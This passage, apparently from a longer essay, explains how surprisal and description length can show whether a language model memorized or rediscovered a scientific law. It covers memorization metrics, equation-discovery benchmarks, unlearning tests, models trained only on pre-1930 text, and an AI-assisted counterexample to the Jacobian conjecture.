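With the modern model, the law takes fewer bits than the 10-bit pointer into a handbook of 1,000 formulas, because the prompt has narrowed the subject to black-body radiation. With the older model, it takes 17 bits, close to the 20 bits for a pointer to Wien's law plus an edit. The table shows that almost half of those 17 bits encode the "− 1" and another 4 encode the division, since most books printed Wien's law as a product.

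Textbooks often write 1/(e^(bν/T) − 1) as a separate factor. If that spelling were as probable as the one in the table, adding its probability would reduce each total by 1 bit. Encoding the values of a and b would add a few bits to both totals.

### Memorization as a difference between two models

The gap between the columns, 13.8 bits, is an estimate of how much the modern model's training has told it about this formula. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorization by a difference of this kind. They argue that getting a model to output a text doesn't prove that it memorized the text, since a suitable prompt can make a model output almost anything. A model can also produce the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ either from memory or by doing the arithmetic. They therefore compare the trained model, the target, with a reference model that represents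 general knowledge of the kind of text in question. For a text x,

memorization = K(x | reference) − K(x | reference, target)

Since nobody can compute K, they use the models' probabilities:

memorization ≈ −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max{p_target(x), p_ref(x)}

The second term uses whichever model gives the text a higher probability. If that is the target model, memorization is the difference between the two surprisals; otherwise it is zero. (A real code would need one more bit to tell the receiver which model to use.) For 2¹⁰⁰, a reference model that can do the arithmetic also gives the right digits a high probability, so the measured memorization is small.

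Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize by training small models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. Because the tokens were random, a model could compress a sequence only by memorizing it. The total amount a model memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter as the training data grew.

At that rate, a model of 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, though this extrapolates from models of at most 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves an average of 0.002 bits of memory per token. In their experiments, as the training data grew, leaving less memory per token, it became harder to tell from a model's probabilities whether a given text was in the data. They predict that for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter,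 the usual test does no better than guessing on a typical text.

Unlike a typical text, a famous law is repeated in thousands of books, so a comparison of surprisals may well detect that it was in the training data. The comparison may miss a formula that appeared once in an obscure paper. The method can therefore provide evidence that a model has memorized a law, but a result near zero is weak evidence that the law was absent from the training data.

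### What a fair reference model would be

The meaning of the difference depends on the reference model. For their experiments on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on much more data than the target, including the target's own training texts. That suits their purpose of separating details of particular texts from general patterns. It would be useless for testing whether a model has memorized Planck's law, because both models would have seen the law and would code it in about 3 bits, making the difference close to zero.

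The test needs a reference model that could not have seen the law but otherwise matches the target. Morris and colleagues note that an existing measure, counterfactual memorization, fits their definition with this kind of reference. It compares the target with a model of the same family trained without the text in question. Removing one paper isn't enough for a law, because textbooks, lecture notes and exercises restate it and later work builds on it. Removing everything that depends on Planck's law would remove most of modern physics, so the reference would differ from the target by much more than one formula. The comparison is cleanest for recent laws that few people have used yet.

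Retraining a large model for each law is also expensive. A cheaper reference is an earlier model from the same family whose training data end before the law was published, or, for historical laws, a model trained only on old text. But the earlier model is usually less capable, so if the newer one codes the law in 14 fewer bits, some of that difference may come from its better general knowledge of physics.

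Control formulas can correct for this. Suppose the assessor collects twenty formulas of similar length from the same field, all published after both models' training cutoffs. If the newer model encodes these in 3 fewer bits on average, then about 11 of the 14 bits are specific to the law under test. If the savings on the controls typically vary by 4 bits, an excess of 11 bits is well outside their normal variation. The controls must be correct as well as unseen, because a more capable model should move probability away from false formulas. The assessor should also keep negative differences, since replacing them with zero, as the memorization formula does, would inflate the controls' average.

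### The surprisal of scientific papers

Researchers used similar scores for whole works before they applied large language models to this. In *Quantifying Novelty and Influence, and the Patterns of Paradigm Shifts*, Park, Nam and Park (2019) studied 900 piano works by 19 composers. They scored each piece by how improbable its chord changes were, given either all earlier pieces in the collection or only the composer's own earlier pieces. The two scores usually agreed, but Muzio Clementi's pieces differed much more from his own earlier work than from other people's, so his novelty depended on the choice of B. Park and colleagues also measured an earlier composer's influence on a later piece by removing that composer's works from the background and recording how much less probable the piece became. Morris and colleagues later used the same kind of subtraction for memory.

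Wang measured the word-level surprisal of 80 short papers from a series of workshops on identifying authors. The 25 papers that three experts all called novel had a higher average surprisal than the rest (p = 0.005). But the experts did not consider eight of the high-scoring papers novel. Two of these were full of formulas and mathematical notation, and another contained nonstandard syntax. A model trained on encyclopedia articles assigns low probability to such text regardless of the ideas in it.

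Zhang and Evans (2025) ran a far larger test in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*. They scored the abstracts of more than two million papers with five open models, using only papers published after each model's training data ended. Their score is perplexity, 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token. They also asked 11 scholars to name surprising and unsurprising papers, and collected papers behind the breakthroughs that magazines chose for 2024. The table gives the averages for one model, Llama-3-8B, and its last column converts the average perplexity into bits.

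| Papers | Average perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Named as surprising by scholars | 13.20 | 3.72 |
| Linked to *Nature*'s ten people of the year | 12.25 | 3.61 |
| Retracted | 11.99 | 3.58 |
| *Physics World*'s ten breakthroughs | 11.02 | 3.46 |
| Named as unsurprising by scholars | 9.63 | 3.27 |
| All papers | 9.19 | 3.20 |

Surprisal tracks what scientists find surprising. But the retracted papers also scored well above the average paper, and with this model they scored above the physics breakthroughs. With the other three models used for this comparison, the retracted papers scored below the breakthroughs but still above average. An abstract can be improbable because it reports something new or something false.

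In the natural and social sciences, each unit of log perplexity multiplied a paper's odds of appearing in the top 5 percent of journals by at least 1.72, and in the bottom 5 percent by at least 1.65. These effects are small for a single paper. If the logarithm is natural, the average surprising paper is about a third of a unit above the average paper, which at 1.72 per unit raises the odds of a top journal by about 22 percent. Conference review scores also rose with perplexity, but the weakest correlation was only 0.03. In the arts and humanities, by contrast, high-perplexity papers were much less likely to appear in top journals.

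Zhang and Evans warn that the method fails if the model was trained on the papers it scores. Publication dates don't fully rule this out, because many papers circulate as preprints for months before a journal publishes them. To check that the scores didn't just reflect phrasing, Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words per abstract with synonyms, and perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation. A change that small matters little when comparing large groups of papers, but it is too large when measuring a single law. In a 300-token abstract, a rise in perplexity from 9 to 10 adds 46 bits, about as many as it takes to encode an entire new formula.

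Averages per token are also the wrong measure for a law. Park and colleagues divided by length because otherwise any piece would score as more novel just for being longer. But a longer law does take more bits to state, and it must shorten the description of the data by at least that many bits to be worth including, so its description length is the total over all its tokens.

### Why an improbable formula is not yet a discovery

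Surprisal measures how likely a text is to appear after the prompt, not how likely it is to be true. A popular misconception takes few bits to encode. A model that goes beyond its training data will produce both new laws and new mistakes, and a new mistake can take as many bits as a new law.

Uzunoglu and colleagues give a theory of how the two are related. They divide all possible statements into three groups. The first contains statements that appeared in the training data. The second is a relatively small set they call a frontier of possible truths, which the data make plausible but don't settle. The third is a vast number of arbitrary statements, almost all false. An earlier theory by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which made discovery practically impossible.

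On the frontier, each statement has some probability of being true given the training data. Let γ be the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often the model generates each statement. Then the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations (false statements) on the frontier is

γ / (1 − γ)

If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model will produce on average one hallucination for each discovery. Statements from beyond the frontier add more hallucinations and hardly any discoveries. A model that stayed closer to what the data already imply could produce fewer hallucinations per discovery, but its discoveries would be more incremental.

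The formula is simple arithmetic, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that the training data leave every frontier statement uncertain. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on these probabilities are hard to estimate. Their experiments test a related prediction, that a model makes more discoveries if more of its training examples appear only once. The reasoning is based on a statistical estimate by I. J. Good, which implies that if many items in a sample occur only once, the sample probably missed many others.

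They trained two open models on materials from the November 2024 version of a database and asked them for materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements occurred only once in the training set. As that share rose from 0 to 100 percent, one model's success rate within 16 attempts rose from 21.3 to 27.8 percent. A second task, predicting single edits to DNA sequences, showed the same trend. The trend also held when they kept the number of different element combinations fixed, but it disappeared when they trained the model on the same examples three or five times.

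The link between discovery and hallucination depended on the test. For unseen materials from the same 2024 version of the database, the two increased together, as the theory predicts. For materials added later, 98 to 99 percent of the model's output was new in any case, and a higher share of one-of-a-kind training examples turned some hallucinations into discoveries. Better training data can therefore improve the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations.

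Uzunoglu and colleagues also used surprisal to check that the later materials were new. Before the extra training, both models gave significantly more bits per token to the files describing these materials than to the files for the training materials. All of the materials were database entries, however, so the check could show only that the later ones were unfamiliar. The researchers had to compare a model's own proposals with the database to find out which were right.

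Measurements provide the evidence for or against a proposed law. If a candidate starts with even odds against the baseline and then shortens the description of new readings by 10 bits, its odds rise to about 1,000 to 1. Without an independent estimate of the starting odds, the assessor has to take them from the code itself. A high surprisal then counts against the law until the law has saved at least that many bits on the data. At the earlier estimate of 3.3 bits saved per long-wavelength reading, Planck's law would have offset its 17-bit surprisal under the older model after six readings.

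## Testing whether a system recalled the law

A recalled formula looks the same as one worked out from data. Nobody can list everything a large language model absorbed in training, and comparing surprisals gives only indirect evidence about whether it recalled a particular law. Testers therefore change the conditions and check whether the system still finds the law. They can hide cues that might prompt a memory, change the law so that no remembered formula fits, train the knowledge out of the model, or use a model trained only on text that predates the law.

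### Hiding the cues

The easiest test is to give the system the description of the problem without the measurements and count how often it outputs the law anyway. One success in four attempts corresponds to a description length of 2 bits for the law, given what the system already knows.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used this check to build *LLM-SRBench*, a benchmark for equation discovery. They rearranged textbook equations and threw out any that a language model could produce without data. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models they then tested, still produced 8 of the remaining 111 without data, so a law that doesn't appear in a few samples from one model may well appear in later ones. They also found that, on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a small Llama model's error dropped suddenly within the first few rounds of attempts. They took this as a sign of memory, since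 a search guided by data should improve more gradually.

Other tests keep the data and hide the names. In *LLM-ACES*, Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to search for equations. In each of 100 rounds, they showed it the best equation so far and its error, and asked for new candidates. With the original names in place, the model exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations and 17 of 63 systems in ODEBench, a collection of differential equations from physics, biology and mathematics. They then replaced the names and technical terms in ODEBench with generic labels such as x₀ and x₁ but kept the numbers. The model exactly recovered only 2 of the 63 systems, although it still found good approximations, with a typical error of about 10⁻⁴ of the variance. They did not repeat the test with anonymous Feynman equations, so it is unknown how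 many of those 31 recoveries depended on the names.

The anonymous systems could be solved. In the full LLM-ACES system, the language model only suggests which operators to try, a regression program fits the equations, and the system can request new data where its candidate equations make different predictions. The full system recovered the form of about 70 percent of the component equations in the anonymous ODEBench. A version of the regression program that also requested data but used no language model recovered 62 percent.

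Names also carry legitimate information, so we should not treat the whole drop from 17 to 2 as recall. A model that sees the words "population growth" can try the terms that biologists usually use, as a human scientist would. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of names using equations invented for LLM-SRBench, which no model could have memorized whole. They asked a language model for possible terms and fitted formulas built from them. When they hid the names and the subject, the share of formulas with accurate predictions fell from 49.8 to 41.1 percent, and the share with the right form fell from 8.1 to 2.7 percent.

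Invented equations can serve as controls. Suppose hiding the names cuts the success rate on a known law from 1/2 to 1/32, which adds 4 bits to the law's description length. If hiding them cuts the success rate on comparable invented laws from 1/5 to 1/10, which adds 1 bit, then about 3 of the 4 bits come from remembering the known law.

A system can also recognize a known law from the data. If a fit to three anonymous variables produces the coefficients 10, 28 and 8/3, anyone who has studied chaos will recognize the Lorenz equations. Rescaling the variables and time by random factors disguises the coefficients, but the combination of terms remains recognizable.

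### Changing the law

LLM-SRBench changes the equations themselves, in two ways. To make the 111 transformed problems, Shojaee and colleagues picked an input variable in a Feynman equation and solved for it with computer algebra. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, could become a formula for the distance between two bodies given the force between them. They kept only equations that the software could solve and that were no more complex than the originals.

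A transformed equation may look unfamiliar, but it takes few bits to state given the original. Specifying one of 100 equations takes 6.6 bits, and specifying one of up to eight variables takes at most 3 more. If a system recovers the original but fails on the transformed version, it probably memorized the formula's written form. Even a system that succeeds on both may have recalled the law and rearranged it.

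The other 128 problems are synthetic. GPT-4o listed terms common in a field and invented uncommon ones, and the benchmark's makers combined both kinds in each equation. For example, an equation in reaction kinetics might contain the common term −kA and the invented saturation term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. A numerical solver then checked that each equation had a solution, GPT-4o judged whether it was novel in its context, and two experts checked that it was plausible.

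In 2025 the best systems solved 31.5 percent of the transformed problems and 28.1 percent of the synthetic ones. Many later papers use a numerical standard, under which a formula passes if about 95 percent of its predictions are within 1 percent of the true values. By that standard, *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 40.5 percent on the transformed problems and averaged 48.3 percent across the four synthetic fields, using a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. SR-Scientist, the best published language-model system in Yao and colleagues' comparison, reached 63.6 percent on the synthetic problems. It found the right form in less than 8 percent of them, so most of its passing formulas were close approximations with the wrong form.

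### What a fixed list of operators can find

To test whether the synthetic problems require any scientific knowledge, Yao and colleagues wrote a search program that is not given the meanings of the variables. It uses the operators +, −, ×, ÷ and powers, and the functions sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root, all taken from an earlier published system. From these it builds a fixed list of terms, such as v², sin(av) and products of two variables. The list has 10 terms for a problem with one variable, 30 for two and 60 for three.

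The program starts with a formula that is linear in every variable. It tries adding each remaining term, refitting all the parameters each time, and keeps the term that reduces the error most. It stops after five additions, or earlier if the best new term improves the fit by less than 0.1 percent.

On 129 synthetic problems (a later copy of the benchmark has one more problem than the original), this program met the 1 percent standard on 77.7 percent, averaged over four runs. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, it passed on 62.6 percent, against 49.4 percent for SR-Scientist. It also found the right form more often, in 19.8 percent of the problems. A system can therefore score high on this benchmark without any knowledge of chemistry or biology. The systems had different computing budgets, so these figures don't show that the program is a better discoverer in general.

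The list also limits how many bits it takes to specify the form of these equations. For three variables, the program chooses at most five terms from the 57 that aren't already in its starting formula. There are about 4.6 million ways to do that, so a receiver who has the list needs about 22 bits to learn the form of the law. For one variable, 9 bits are enough. The parameter values take extra bits in both cases. An equation that is absent from the literature can therefore take fewer bits than a 45-bit formula spelled out symbol by symbol, because its parts are familiar, and the system that found it may deserve little credit for scientific insight.

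Yao and colleagues tested what a language model adds by running the same search on the fixed list, on terms the model proposed, and on both combined. They repeated the comparison with a weaker list that held only powers and products of the variables. The table gives the percentage of problems passed at 1 percent.

| Terms available to the search | Full list | Powers and products only |
|---|---|---|
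| Fixed list alone | 77.7 | 27.5 |
| List plus model's terms, names hidden | 77.7 | 49.8 |
| List plus model's terms, names shown | 77.3 | 58.1 |

Adding the language model's terms to the full list slightly lowered the score, because a search that adds one term at a time can choose a wrong term when it has more candidates. The model's terms alone, with names shown, solved 257 of the 516 runs (129 problems, four runs each), and the full list also solved 254 of those 257. Adding the model's terms to the weaker list more than doubled the score. The language model therefore has useful knowledge, but on this benchmark it mostly duplicates a list of ordinary functions. A limitation of this comparison is that the model could contribute at most 34 terms per problem, while the three-variable list had 60.

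In a further experiment on 15 problems, Yao and colleagues deleted the family of functions that the true equation needed, such as exponentials, and compared the result with deleting the same number of irrelevant terms. Deleting the needed family lowered the score by 10 percentage points at the 1 percent standard, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 21.7, so they treat the result as only suggestive. Under a much stricter standard, which also tests the formula outside the range of the training data, the score fell by 20 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 36.7. On the four problems that needed exponentials, the score did not fall at the looser standard but fell by 25 points at the stricter one. Other functions can evidently imitate an exponential over a limited range, so a tester who wants to know whether a system found the law, and not merely a good fit, should test the formula outside the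 range of the training data.

### Worlds with different physics

A fixed list of terms helps only when the tester has already named the relevant variables. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 simulated worlds in which a language model agent must also work out what affects the motion. Some contain invisible particles, an extra dimension or a force that changes over time. The agent places test particles, receives their noisy trajectories, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. It then submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes if the program's normalized prediction error is below 0.1 and another language model, using a rubric written by experts, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

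On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds and GPT-5.5 passed 22 percent. With five attempts, Claude passed half and GPT-5.5 passed 36 percent. Stronger models have since replaced both. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but gained less from further experiments, and Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the parameters. Counting the bits in the submitted programs would penalize needlessly flexible laws.

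An unfamiliar world can still follow a known law. One of the 22 worlds has a force that decreases exponentially with distance, which physicists know as the Yukawa force. An agent that solves this world has recognized a known law from data rather than invented it. Wiemann and colleagues keep 11 of the worlds private because a published world can end up in the next model's training data.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes altered worlds in everyday language, without modern physics terms. A model must infer the rules from 10 to 12 observations, restate them in usable form, and predict new cases. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, called Decay World, changes the laws in four domains at once. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and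 Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

In Decay World, the models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often computed the wrong ratio because they reverted to the relations of real physics. A wrong answer that would be right in our world is unusually direct evidence of recall. A low score in an altered world can also understate a system's ability, because knowledge that would help with a real problem causes errors there. Aristotle's mechanics is a weaker test of discovery than the other two, since descriptions of it are common in training text. Zhang included it to see whether models can set aside the objections that usually accompany it.

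### Removing the knowledge

All of these tests leave the system's memory intact. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposed, but did not run, a test that uses unlearning to remove a known result from a model and then asks the model to derive it again. Unlearning is further training that makes a model lose specific knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Yang argued that the tester should also remove the result's paraphrases, the lemmas that imply it and any chain of facts that leads to it. Yang calls this set the forget-closure. The tester then checks whether any of this knowledge remains, gives the model permitted axioms and tools, and grades its answer with a proof checker or hidden test suite.

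In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a narrower version of this on 20 classic algorithms, using three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They rewarded a model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the target algorithm. Then they gave it programming problems that only an algorithm as efficient as the target could solve in the time allowed. The model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels, could run code, and received comments on failed solutions.

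Without hints, every model failed every attempt to recover 9 of the 20 algorithms. The table shows five examples for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. "Forgotten" is the percentage of test questions on which the model revealed nothing about the algorithm, and the other columns give the percentage of successful attempts.

| Algorithm | Forgotten | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
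| Kadane (largest sum of consecutive numbers) | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 72 | 56 | 70 | 86 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (text search) | 95 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| Strassen (matrix multiplication) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler (undoing a text rearrangement) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Kadane's algorithm is the best example of rediscovery, because the model's answers to the test questions showed no trace of it and the model still found it almost every time. It is also short and simple. Dijkstra's algorithm is a doubtful example, because the model's answers to more than a quarter of the test questions revealed something about it.

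A hint gives the model information it would otherwise have to supply, so the hints give a rough idea of how far an algorithm is from what the model can produce alone. The step-by-step hints describe the whole procedure, so success with one shows little more than the ability to program it. When all 128 attempts fail, the true success rate is probably below about 2.3 percent, which means the algorithm probably takes more than 5 bits to specify. This is only a lower bound, so the test can't distinguish an algorithm that would take 10 bits from one that would take 100.

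Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on what the models could invent, because any leftover knowledge would make recovery easier. That holds only if unlearning does no other harm. They trained the models not to reveal an algorithm, and a model could learn this by withholding an idea it still has. The models did well with detailed hints, which is evidence against a general refusal, but some lost other abilities. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, its score on competition mathematics problems fell from 82 to 46 percent. Its failure to reinvent that algorithm is therefore weak evidence that it had relied on recall before.

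They also tried a milder intervention on four models, two of them larger. They left the models unchanged and only prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. The average success rate fell by 23 percentage points, with large drops for complicated algorithms and hardly any for Euclid's. Writing the name apparently helps a model retrieve the rest of the algorithm, even when the model has to supply the name itself.

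Nobody in this work removed a full forget-closure, and Zhao and colleagues leave other sciences to future research. Removing the full forget-closure of a central law such as Planck's would again remove much of physics.

### Models trained only on old text

A model can't recall a law that was absent from its training data, so several groups have trained models from scratch on text written before a cutoff date. Telling a modern model to act as if it were living in 1900 is no substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge.

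The largest model in the table is talkie, which was trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM. A developer who goes by mhla made GPT-1905, whose training text, according to mhla's *GPT-1905*, includes Planck's early work but neither special relativity nor the photon. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces a set of Polish models and also describes the Ranke-4B family.

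| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 | 260 | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 54 | before 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 | 80 | 1913 to 1946, by version |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 | 40 | before 1905 |

For recent laws, an assessor could use a series of language models such as ChronoGPT, which has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The assessor could then compare versions to find the year in which a formula's description suddenly becomes shorter.

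Levine and colleagues measured the surprisal of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal, in bits per byte of text, rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. We would expect this from a model that wasn't trained on text about those events, but it doesn't prove a clean cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a similar measure on classical Chinese models, using historical annals. Four general-purpose models without a cutoff scored between 0.99 and 1.01. A model trained on old texts scored 1.09, indicating higher surprisal for the later years, although its training data included the work used in the test. Later text can have higher surprisal for models trained on old text because of style alone.

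Asking a model directly about later events reveals leaks more clearly. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text for anachronisms, but later text may get through when a library misdates a book or an old book has a modern introduction. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages can also insert present-day facts, so Levine and colleagues used older software, which makes many more spelling errors.

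Modern knowledge can also enter a model through chat training. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers during this training, and afterwards the smaller version answered in lists. Luo and colleagues restrict the answers in their instruction training to vocabulary from historical documents. An assessor can avoid the problem by using the base model.

#### Attempts to reach later physics

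The most direct attempt so far uses GPT-1900, a sister model of GPT-1905. Its developer gave it evidence about the photoelectric effect, black-body radiation and radioactive decay, and used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning about why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain them. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation and calls a later version the best.

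This is some way from rediscovering Planck's law, because explaining why an old theory fails doesn't require the new formula. Whoever chose the three experiments knew they would matter, and every reward based on modern physics gives the model a little information about that physics. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* also reports that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and describes a new line of models trained without it.

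Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether talkie can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Their first results concern programming, which the model's training data can't have covered. After seeing examples of Python code, the model solved a few simple problems. In one case, given a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote the inverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The solution was new to the model, but its description is very short given the original function.

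Even a perfect cutoff removes only text written after a given date, and a formula can be older than the law it is known for. Yukawa's force law, published in 1935, is a weaker test for talkie than its date suggests, because Debye and Hückel had used the same exponential formula in 1923 for the electric potential around an ion in a salt solution. The assessor has to search the older literature for the formula as well as the law.

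For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. An assessor could estimate what the modern model has memorized by using talkie as the reference. The modern model scored higher on standard tests, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 only halved the gap, so the comparison would still need control formulas.

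### What each result supports

These tests give evidence about what information the system had beforehand, though success and failure are rarely equally informative. None of them can show by itself that a law is new to science, which requires a search of the literature.

| Test | The system succeeds | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| No data | It recalled the law or derived it from the description | It needed the data, or more attempts |
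| Names hidden | Rediscovery is more likely, unless the data identify the law | It relied on recall or on general knowledge of the subject |
| Law changed | It can find some laws it hasn't seen, perhaps from familiar parts | Its memory of the real law may have misled it |
| Knowledge removed | Rediscovery, if the removal was complete | It relied on recall, or the removal damaged other abilities |
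| Old text only | Rediscovery, if nothing leaked | Very little, since the model may simply be too weak |

The tests also differ in what they measure. Withholding the data or the names can show how a particular system reached a particular law. Changing the laws shows what that system can do on other problems, and training a model on old text tests a different system. If talkie derived a law from 1935, this would show that the law could be derived from the older literature, but a modern model that outputs the same law could still have recalled it.

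If a candidate law appears to be new, the assessor can't use a model that predates the law's publication, but the two tests that take the least effort, withholding the data and withholding the names, still work. If the system often outputs the formula without the data, it may contain private knowledge of the law, or the law may follow from what is already in the prompt. If the system needs the data but not the names, the assessor should next run a search with a fixed list of operators. If that search finds the same formula, the law can still be new, but finding it did not require the language model's scientific knowledge.

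## Laws and theorems that follow from what is already known

A formula can be missing from every book in B and still have almost no conditional complexity, because a short program can compute it from B. Take Newton's laws of motion and gravitation as B, and suppose nobody has yet written down Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from its star to the length of its year. (In history Kepler's law came first, in 1619, and Newton published his laws in 1687.) On a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass M, gravity accelerates the planet by GM/r², and circular motion at speed v requires an acceleration of v²/r. Setting the two equal gives v² = GM/r. The planet travels 2πr in one period T, so v = 2πr/T, and therefore

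T² = 4π²r³/(GM)

Written as T = θr^(3/2), the law has seven symbols (×, θ, pow, r, ÷, 3, 2), which take 28 bits with an alphabet of sixteen. A receiver who has Newton's laws and a computer algebra program needs fewer bits. If B lists sixteen quantities that describe an orbit, the sender only needs to name the two that the law relates, and the receiver's program can derive the formula. There are 120 possible pairs, so naming one takes about 7 bits.

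*Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives the general rule that the output of a deterministic computation is at most as complex as its input and program together, up to a constant. If the input is B, which both parties already have, only the program adds to the description length. The program's running time isn't counted, so a derivation that takes a second and one that takes longer than the age of the universe can have the same description length.

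The formula codes in the earlier sections don't have this problem, because they spell out or edit formulas without deriving anything. But they err in the opposite direction, giving Kepler's law 28 bits whether or not Newton's laws imply it. If the baseline may use only formulas written in B, the law also yields a net saving on a table of planets, so an assessor would score a consequence of known physics as new physics.

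### Finding a proof by trying everything

For mathematics the rule has a stranger result. Suppose B contains a set of axioms, a program that checks proofs, and a conjecture S that nobody has proved. The sender can transmit this program:

1. Go through all strings of symbols in order of length.
2. Run the checker on each one.
3. Print the first string that is a valid proof of S.

If S has a proof, the program will print one. Apart from the pointer to S, the program's length is the same for every conjecture, so the first proof of a famous conjecture adds only a constant number of bits to B. A small change lets the program search for proofs of S and of its negation at the same time, so the sender doesn't need a bit to say which is right. If the axioms prove neither, the program runs forever and the argument fails.

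No one could run such a program on an interesting problem. For a proof of 10,000 bits, it might have to check about 2^10,000 strings, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The program finds the shortest proof, which may look nothing like the one a mathematician would publish. Describing a particular published proof can take many more bits, but the extra bits only specify which of the valid proofs it is.

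An assessor should count the bits that identify a statement separately from the bits that prove it. If the statement is one of 1,000 problems on a public list, 10 bits are enough to identify it. If nobody has posed it before, the sender may need 45 bits to write it down. If one in a thousand statements of that length is provable, knowing that this one is provable saves only about 10 bits, because the receiver could in principle list the provable statements and the sender could point to the right one with about 35 bits. So a theorem that nobody had conjectured can have substantial conditional complexity, while the solution of a famous open problem has hardly any.

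### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture was on such lists for decades. It concerns maps that send each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of a map describes how it stretches small volumes near each point, and wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map has a local inverse. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere always has a polynomial inverse. If so, such a map could never send two different points to the same place.

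Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the refutation to July 19, 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. With u = 1 + xy as shorthand, the map is

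F₁ = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

F₂ = y + 3x(u²z + y²(3u + 1))

F₃ = x(2 − x(3y + xz))

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. This takes a few minutes to check, and Ramos and colleagues also verified it with the proof checker Isabelle.

Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" but considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find the map. The Jacobian determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables can have degree as high as 18, and all of its non-constant coefficients must vanish, which gives about 1,300 equations. Each of the map's three components has at most 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 to adjust.

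The length of the formula leads to the same conclusion. With the definition of u, the three lines above contain 56 symbols, or 224 bits with an alphabet of sixteen. Trying every string of that length would take about 10⁶⁷ attempts. But a short program can try every polynomial map in order and check each one, so the counterexample has almost no complexity conditional on B. The person who asked also supplied the 10 bits needed to pick out the problem.

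Thanks to later explanations, a receiver who knows some algebra can now reconstruct the map from a sentence or two. Tao multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. Each pair has five coefficients, and two conditions leave three degrees of freedom. One coefficient of the cubic must equal 1, and so must the resultant, a number that is zero when the two polynomials share a root. The pairs that satisfy both conditions turn out to form a copy of ordinary three-dimensional space, and multiplying them is Alpöge's map in other coordinates. Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this coincidence.

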